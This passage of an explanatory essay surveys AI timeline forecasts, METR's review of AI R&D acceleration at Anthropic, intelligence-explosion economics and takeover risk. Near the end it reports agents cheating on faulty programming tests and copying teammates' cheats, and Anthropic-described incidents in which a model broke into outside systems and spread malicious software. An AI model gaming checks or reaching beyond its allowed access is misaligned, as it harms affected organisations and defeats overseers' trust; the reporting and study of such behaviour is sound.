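| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The requirement is the hardest input to justify, but it affects the date least. Raising it from 20x to 32x delays the date by less than four months, while uncertainty about how much AI helps today moves it by two and a half years.

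Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation gives. In the full model, AI speeds up the research that improves AI, so the doubling time shrinks as an automated coder gets closer. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029 and Eli Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance to a date after October 2070, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model.

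### How the group's dates have moved

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 when the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Readers could think of the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures the group considered possible.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
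|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion for Kokotajlo; AI slightly stronger than an automated coder for Lifland | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its old forecasting model with one that predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Three months later, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier, mainly because the length of tasks that new AI models could complete had kept growing fast.

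The last row shows a larger change than its dates suggest, because a superhuman AI researcher is harder to build than an automated coder. In August, Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. By November, the group's medians were between May and November 2027, assuming nothing slows progress. The forecasters' most important reason was a METR report on Anthropic.

### What METR found at Anthropic

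Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine test scores for unreleased models, internal figures on training and computing power, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. It found that Anthropic's models had gained points on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

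Including models that the public can't use changes this result. Anthropic estimated 1.7x in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. He thinks the internal models rule out that reading.

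METR's overall judgement, which is less precise than the confidence interval, put the acceleration at about 2x, but METR would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the estimate might be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

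Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. The best explanation was the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. A speed-up from a new kind of model might not continue once companies have made full use of it, whereas one from AI doing research could reinforce itself.

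METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because money buys researchers, data and experiments as well as training compute. But if those explained most of the gain, METR's 80% estimate would be too high.

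Anthropic's employees gave much larger numbers. In informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. They also wouldn't imply that the company moves 12 times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up half of a project 12-fold, while the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The project then takes

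0.5 + 0.5 / 12 ≈ 0.54

of the original time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to verify. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

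The hidden evidence is not necessarily stronger than the published evidence, although Mowshowitz reads the report as suggesting that it is. METR disclosed that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this view, which had changed several times during its investigation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

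### From twice the pace to a date in 2027

The AI Futures Project estimated that METR's findings imply a 1.7x speed-up from AI alone. This is roughly what one gets by giving AI 80% of the extra 0.9:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The group responded by extrapolating several recent trends and rerunning the full model.

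| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI keeps getting better at choosing and interpreting experiments at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the capabilities index keeps adding more speed-up than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI helps them keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
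| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The full model gives the earliest date but is also the hardest to trust. The forecasters ran it many times with different inputs and discarded every run that didn't match the 1.7x. That is a good way to learn from new evidence if the model is basically right. But the 1.7x was very unlikely under the model, so the model may be wrong rather than the inputs. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the predicted dates became later.

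The simpler methods don't share that problem, but several use data from the same company, so they aren't independent confirmations. If Anthropic's true acceleration were 1.3x, which METR would not find surprising, AI's contribution would be only

1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 1.24.

Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15–1.3x in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. A value at the low end of METR's range would therefore be little reason to change an earlier forecast.

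Other people drew weaker conclusions from the same report. Mowshowitz would be surprised but not shocked if nobody had come close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown. Ege Erdil, who works with Barnett, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the two did not consider this a huge difference, because a serious plan is needed at either probability. They differ more on the typical case, where Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

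### Christiano's odds

Paul Christiano changed his mind about timelines more than most in late 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano now gives about a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if companies continue on their present course. One reason for the change was how well AI systems had begun to do research in mathematics and computer science. Another was METR's finding that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, even though computing power was limited and new ideas were getting harder to find.

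In three public lectures that November, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the chance would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real chance is much lower because companies will be more careful, but he still considers it exceptionally high.

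His number for the next year is smaller. He put the risk of losing control at closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. These estimates fit together reasonably well. A 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year and an even chance that it would take over give

1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, or about 17%.

An AI takeover need not kill most people. Christiano earlier estimated a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions. If he still believes that, he would put the chance that building AI as fast as possible kills billions of people at about 25%, and the chance that it leads to a takeover with fewer deaths at another 25%.

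Christiano says that no quantitative model or set of similar past events could distinguish a 10% risk from a 50% one, so every figure, including his own, is an opinion. The even odds also combine a forecast of what AI will be able to do with a forecast of what it will try to do, and METR's evidence is relevant only to the first.

### Sixteen-minute tasks

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that forecasters have relied too much on tests. Tests mostly use tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real research involves vague instructions, broken tools and goals that change halfway through. Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 on how often AI succeeded at real work inside the companies. With an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

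Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for tasks that nobody could have completed as described. Estimates based on test scores are about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are still 33 and 41 times his figures. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has used Anthropic's index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

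Part of the gap comes from differences in how people measure task time. METR's tests use the time a generally skilled programmer would take, but somebody who already knows the code may be up to 10 times faster. Adjusting for this would shrink the gap to a factor of about 3 or 4. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, AI would close that gap in seven or eight months.

Naam's evidence about growth is therefore more important than the gap itself. Between June and October, the length of real tasks at OpenAI grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would have predicted. If that continues, the gap will keep getting wider. Four months at one company is a short record, though, and researchers may give AI more awkward jobs as they come to trust it.

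These figures are compatible with METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic. Employees told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant. An assistant that reliably completes 16-minute jobs can save a great deal of time if someone gives it dozens of them a day and corrects the failures. A superhuman AI researcher would have to work without that supervision. Naam's data are therefore weak evidence against a 2x speed-up today, but much stronger evidence against AI replacing the researchers in 2027.

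Anthropic hasn't published comparable figures. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that says AI will soon double its pace of progress.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project regularly compares events with the scenario in *AI 2027*. In April 2026 it estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and by August its estimate was 70–90%. Some of the scenario's predictions failed. The Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects into one by mid-2026, and a survey did not show the expected rise in public attention to AI. In November the group estimated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

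The group has therefore made errors in both directions. In its December 2025 model, it reduced how much it assumed AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, and the METR report suggests that this change was a mistake. METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Christiano says his most obvious error over the years has been expecting slower progress than there was.

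The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, is a cleaner test because several people wrote down probabilities years in advance. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. Christiano had given this an 8% chance by the end of that year, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, AI experts gave it 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave it 2.3%.

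Everyone thought the result unlikely, and the people with the best general records were the most wrong. This was only one event, and being right about a mathematics contest is limited evidence that Yudkowsky is right about extinction. But the result weakens the case for trusting superforecasters' AI dates more because they forecast elections and wars well.

### What surveys have found

Surveys can show how widely researchers share a view, though building AI and predicting it are different skills. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an influential early survey asking when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, and expected superintelligence within 30 years of machines reaching that level. Respondents gave about a 1 in 3 chance that the result would be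 "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity.

About a decade later, in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median dates were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation, compared with 2060 and 2164 in a similar survey one year earlier. AI had improved noticeably in between, but a single year of progress hardly justifies moving the occupation date by 48 years. Many respondents probably had no firm view about when machines could do every job and made up an answer on the spot.

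Survey forecasts depend on how the question is worded as well as on the milestone. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and others how likely the event was within a given number of years. The second wording produced later dates. Müller and Bostrom's milestone was much easier than either of the later ones, since a machine that can do most jobs as well as a typical worker may still be unable to do some jobs at all.

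The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used yet another definition. Its panel considered AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, both assuming that it happens this century. That condition makes the dates look earlier than they are. Someone who gave a 30% chance that it won't happen this century, and answered 2050, would really be giving only

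0.70 × 0.50 = 35%

by 2050.

The AI Futures Project expects top-expert-dominating AI about two decades before this panel expects its own milestone, and differences in wording can't explain most of that gap. Top-expert-dominating AI is the harder target in one respect, because it has to match the best people rather than the top tenth. The panel's word "every" makes its milestone stricter in another, because a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for years. The experts also answered before METR's report and before the mathematical results that changed Christiano's mind, so we don't know how many would give the same date now.

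Surveys about outcomes are even more sensitive to wording:

| Respondents | What they were estimating | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | People's inability to control advanced AI causes the same thing | 10% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
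| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so the second answer should not be higher than the first. Grace and colleagues asked different people each question, and mentioning a specific cause probably made disaster easier to imagine. The tournament's questions also left out disempowerment, so a takeover in which everyone survived in comfort could count as a disaster in the survey of researchers but not in the tournament.

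## How fast the first superhuman researcher could lead to a changed world

Before a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 could change ordinary life, AI research would have to produce superintelligence, and the superintelligence would then have to build things. The first step happens mostly inside data centres and depends on how hard it is to find better algorithms. The second depends on factories, mines and power stations.

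### The software feedback loop

Better AI software gives a company more and better AI researchers, who improve the software further. This software feedback loop can run faster than any loop that involves hardware, because a company can put an improved model to work almost at once, while a chip factory takes years to build. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches that level at today's running costs.

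More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easiest discoveries tend to come first. Economists describe this contest with an equation that Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies to AI. Let *A* be the level of software, meaning how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let *I* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *I*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*).

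Here *λ* is the return to research effort, *β* is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *θ* is a constant. While people do the research, *I* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed number of chips, doubling *A* doubles the number of AI researchers, so *I* grows in proportion to *A* and

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

Progress therefore speeds up if *r* = *λ* / *β* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With *β* = 1, each doubling of *A* takes about 87% as long as the last if *r* = 1.2 (2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87), and about 115% as long if *r* = 0.8.

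*r* determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast. The table assumes software efficiency is tripling each year when AI takes over the research.

| *λ* | *β* | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 115% | Never |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 87% | 4.1 years |
| 1.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 54% | 11 months |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 95% | 10 years |

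The last row uses *λ* and *β* from the default settings of *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy. The row's *r* is slightly higher than the second row's, but the acceleration is much slower because *λ* and *β* are closer together.

The equation can't hold forever. In the second row, software improves a million-fold in the first 4.3 years and another ten-billion-fold in the following four months. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimate that software would reach its limits 6 to 16 factors of ten beyond the level at which AI automates the research, which falls between those two points. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, so dozens of generations wouldn't fit into four months. Companies could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained,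 but nobody knows how much progress that would allow.

### What the estimates of *r* are worth

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used historical data from three areas of AI research and got central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, it would reach ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years.

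Older estimates weakly support the same conclusion. *GATE* uses 1.25, which comes from work by Ege Erdil and colleagues on software such as computer vision and chess programs. In several of the fields they studied, the median estimate was above 1, but the data were too limited to rule out a value below 1.

A rough calculation shows why the range is so wide. When software efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of the first divided by the growth rate of the second. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect published estimates of both. Efficiency has grown 3-fold a year if one counts only the first stage of training, and 3.5-fold or 10-fold a year, depending on the study, if one counts everything. Staff at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold.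 If research effort has roughly tripled each year, the three efficiency figures give

ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.0, ln 3.5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1.

Researchers who disagree only about how to measure the past can therefore expect anything from steady to explosive progress. Data on how the companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers could narrow this range, but they haven't published it.

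A single *r* may also be too simple. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between the returns from making AI cheaper to run and the returns from making it more capable, and shows that both must exceed 1 for the loop to accelerate. A company that could run more and more copies of a mediocre AI researcher without making it more capable might therefore get no explosion.

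There is some evidence that running more copies of an AI researcher would not be enough to create superintelligence. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam finds that running many AI agents in parallel mostly makes work faster, while the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. He admits that he has few experiments to go on. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which many people credit to a large group of agents, suggests that running many agents can sometimes produce a breakthrough. But mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check, so agents can try many bad ideas without losing much time.

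### Whether experiments would hold everything up

AI researchers usually have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing in 2024 on the final training of models it released, and the rest on experiments and other development work. If software improves while the number of chips stays the same, a company gets many more automated researchers, but they have to share the same chips.

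Suppose that experiments account for 40% of what drives research and researchers for 60%, in the sense that doubling only the researchers multiplies research effort by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. Progress then accelerates only if

0.6 × *r* > 1, that is, if *r* > 1.67.

An *r* of 1.2 would no longer be enough, but 1.9 still would. The loop could weaken much more if researchers and chips are poor substitutes for each other. In an extreme version, total research effort is 1 / (0.5/*L* + 0.5/*C*), where *L* is the number of researchers and *C* is computing power, both set to 1 at the start. If computing power stayed fixed, even infinitely many researchers could only double research effort.

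Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for chips and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the first, researchers can make up for scarce chips, so an intelligence explosion is possible. The second assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so the supply of chips limits progress. The dispute is therefore partly about whether small experiments show what will work at full scale. Researchers already predict some results from very small models, and AI might improve these predictions, but an idea that helps a small model sometimes doesn't help a large one.

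The AI Futures Project expects AI to get around the shortage by choosing experiments better. Learning twice as much from each experiment would have the same effect as having twice as many chips. In the group's fastest simulations, AI's judgement about which experiments to run improves quickly enough to keep the loop accelerating without any more computing power. Automating more of the coding would make little difference by then, since researchers would no longer be waiting for code.

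Data could be another bottleneck. AI can practise endlessly on mathematics and programming because a computer can mark the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains why companies may need a new method that lets AI learn from far fewer examples before it gets equally good at everything else. Automated researchers might find one, but they could also spend years improving mainly at tasks whose answers can be checked. That would delay superintelligence even if AI software was improving very fast.

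### Is the loop ten times too weak?

Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 post on the economist Noah Smith's blog, that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. His main reason is that improving AI has diminishing returns at every stage. More capable AI speeds up research less than one might hope, and each further improvement takes more research, computing power and money than the one before. He thinks this would hold even if AI did all the work.

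Naam expects AI to become superhuman in fields where computers can check the results, and thinks it already is in parts of mathematics. He doubts that this will lead to general superintelligence without a major new idea, though he concedes that forecasters have often underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

The best reply is a calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, who are economists and researchers at METR and several universities. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By their estimate, a company needs about 15% more research effort to gain each point as quickly as the last. If a point of capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive, the loop can therefore keep going without extra people or chips. Their rough estimate is that each point has added about 9% since AI coding agents came into use. The loop would have to be

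15 / 9 ≈ 1.7

times as strong to sustain itself, a much smaller gap than Naam's, and they see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising.

Their estimate relies partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and two of the economists describe it as very loose and as a first draft in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026). They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks they considered, so they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

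The loop could also strengthen late and suddenly. Suppose AI does 90% of the work on a project in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual speed. The project goes 10 times as fast. If AI then learns to do 99%, the project goes 100 times as fast, although AI has taken over only another 9% of the work. Measurements made while people still do an important part of the research may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when they do none. The same arithmetic supports Naam's position if the last few per cent are the hardest to automate, which is plausible for tasks such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

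METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled came after both calculations. The finding is a reason to think the loop is getting stronger, but some sceptics quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating after that growth stopped.

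An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose that two processes each account for half of the cost of training a model, and AI learns to make one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls to 50.5% of what it was, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress would speed up while AI improved the processes it was good at improving, then slow down until it could improve the rest. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt".

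This evidence doesn't give a firm date for superintelligence, but it makes extreme forecasts in either direction hard to defend. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an automated coder within one year and a 60% chance within three. The group's model had given 26% and 43%. Lifland raised the three-year figure more because the model left out AI's ability to design and build better chips.

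### From better software to more factories

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes two feedback loops besides the one in which AI improves AI software. In the first, AI designs better chips. In the second, AI and robots make more chips, which requires factories. If a shortage of computing power stopped the software loop, these slower loops could still restart it.

Technology could advance quickly even before there were many robots. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the amount of mental work that AI can do grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. At first this matters little because AI starts from so far behind. But suppose AI did as much research as people in one year and ten times as much the next. Total effort would rise from twice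 the human level to 11 times, which would take about 35 years at 5% a year. They use this reasoning to predict a century's progress within a decade. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and particle physics, to speed up less.

Once robots can do every job in a factory, physical growth needs no new discoveries. A second identical factory doubles output, and the two can then build two more. This is why Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, think the case for a self-reinforcing loop is stronger in industry than in software, where each idea is harder to find than the last.

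How fast such an economy could grow depends mainly on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment. Suppose that $1.40 worth of machines and buildings can produce $1 worth of new ones each year, after replacing whatever wears out. If robots put everything they make into further growth, the doubling time is

1.4 × ln 2 ≈ 0.97 years.

Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar result from American statistics on what each industry buys from the others. It treats labour as free, since robots would do it, and finds that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth*, Binder defends the estimate even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

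Davidson and MacAskill discuss much shorter doubling times. They imagine three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without human help, and finally factories assemble products atom by atom. Doubling times might eventually fall to a week. Some living things copy themselves in much less than a week, so the laws of physics allow it, but nobody has built a machine that can do it from raw materials.

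| Doubling time | What it describes | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Robot production today | 30 years |
| 1 year | Binder's fully automated economy | 10 years |
| 1 week | Davidson and MacAskill's fastest case | 10 weeks |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* and is an average over many kinds of robot. Production can't grow much faster than it does now until new factories open. Most parts are easy to get, but humanoid robots also need very precise gears, and current suppliers could make enough for only about 500,000 robots a year. That is about 30 times current output, so production would take about 15 years to reach the limit if it doubled every three years, but only 5 if it doubled every year. Epoch AI expects suppliers to raise the limit as demand grows.

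Binder doesn't regard raw materials as a hard barrier either. An economy that runs short of one metal can use lower-grade ore or switch to another material, though this takes more energy and equipment. Energy sets a firmer limit. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries almost 9,000 times as much energy as people now use, so if energy use doubled every year, industry would need all of it in about 13 years. If the energy came from nuclear fusion instead, the waste heat would make the planet unlivable well before then. In Greenblatt's account of a takeover, industrial growth could kill people this way unless the AI systems slowed down or moved their factories into space.

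Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that people adopt new technology slowly applies less to robot factories than to offices and hospitals, because a factory in a desert can run without customers changing how they work. It does need land, permits and electricity, and a government could refuse all three. But refusing would put its country at a disadvantage. If a country with 1% of the world's industry doubled its output every year while everyone else grew at 3%, it would outproduce the rest of the world combined in about seven years. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian governments might have an advantage, so a country that wasn't the first to build superintelligence could still overtake the others in industrial output.

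### Time to notice and bargain

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger of speed by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its actual pace. The bombing of Hiroshima would have come three months after the start of the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

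If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen sooner. But people would still think, argue and vote at their old speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through a century of ordinary change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers could help, but people would still need time to understand the advice and decide whether to trust it.

Some dangers would also speed up more than the defences against them. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer every dose of a vaccine. They expect the gap to be smaller in computer security, where attack and defence both run at the speed of software.

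Speed also affects bargaining. In Fearon's model of war, the best deal that people can get shrinks as the AI systems' chance of winning rises. Suppose that chance equals the AI systems' share of the combined strength. If they start with a tenth of people's strength, their chance is about 9%. Suppose also that a treaty takes two years to negotiate. If the AI systems' relative strength doubles every three years, their chance of winning is 14% when the talks end. If it doubles every year, the chance is 29%. If it doubles every month, they are more than a million times stronger than people, who then have nothing to bargain with.

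In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith doubts that slowing AI down would help much. He argues that if an explosion is possible, halving the pace of progress might delay it only from 2028 to 2030, and it would still move too fast for safety researchers to keep up. This is a good argument against policies that only delay the start of the explosion, but it doesn't apply to policies that slow the explosion itself, for example by limiting how much more capable AI may become in a given period. Two extra years between the first superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence would be more useful than two extra years beforehand, because researchers could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones.

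If superintelligence came soon after the first superhuman researcher but robot production grew slowly, people's manual labour would give them leverage. A superintelligence with few robots would still need humans to run power stations and repair data centres. At 17,000 humanoid robots a year, roughly today's output, replacing 100 million manual workers one for one would take almost 6,000 years. If output doubled every year, it would take 12 or 13 years, and if it doubled every week, about four months. People could use that time to demand lasting guarantees, but only if they knew they needed them. A superintelligence that wanted to avoid a confrontation could pay workers well until it had enough robots to replace them.

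## Whether trained AI systems would care about people

Once robots had replaced the last workers, people would survive only if a superintelligence cared about them or expected somebody to reward it for sparing them. Greenblatt thinks there is a fair chance that AI systems would care at least a little, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that is very unlikely with today's training methods. Researchers can study current models, which learn from human writing and then from ratings of their answers, but they cannot examine a superintelligence to settle the question.

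A system might treat people well only while this earns it good ratings, so helpful behaviour does not prove that it cares about them. A system that did care would avoid harming people even when the harm would help with its task and go unpunished. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where the task conflicts with people's interests.

### Models that mostly behave well

Optimists expect AI systems to acquire some concern for people by imitating them. Developers also train models to follow written principles and show a particular character, and in everyday use this mostly works. In April 2026, Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* described Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as highly aligned by the standards of language models. The model was more honest than its predecessors and made fewer overeager mistakes. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model's failures could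 still be the most dangerous so far, because people would trust a more capable model with more important work and watch it less.

Some models also follow the rules when they could gain by breaking them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems that included one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and an agent could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Some agents could also see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 such cases.

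A perfect record doesn't rule out occasional cheating. A model that cheated 1% of the time would have a 43% chance of getting through 84 cases without cheating (0.99⁸⁴ ≈ 0.43). The result makes it unlikely that Opus 5.5 would cheat more than about 3.5% of the time in this situation, but a system making millions of decisions a day could do a lot of damage even if it cheated far less often than that. Results for one model also may not apply to related models. Vaid cites another team's finding that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

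### How cheating spreads

Most of the other models did much worse. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and every OpenAI model in them became far more likely to cheat after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted. These are some of the main results:

| Situation | Agents who cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team with no earlier work to look at, after reading that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
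| After seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| After seeing a cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had, in nearly every case, rejected | 34% |

The experiments are relevant because they measure how firmly a model sticks to a rule when others break it, and advanced AI systems would probably work mostly with other AI systems. Cheating on a programming test is still very different from harming people. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. A developer who tested the same model only by itself would have missed most of this cheating.

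Honesty could also spread. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning, and only 2 after a second warning. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a new problem. But warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after one warning. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so we can't use them to estimate how often cheating would start in ordinary work.

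### When models harmed real organisations

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity exercise run without the usual safeguards. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

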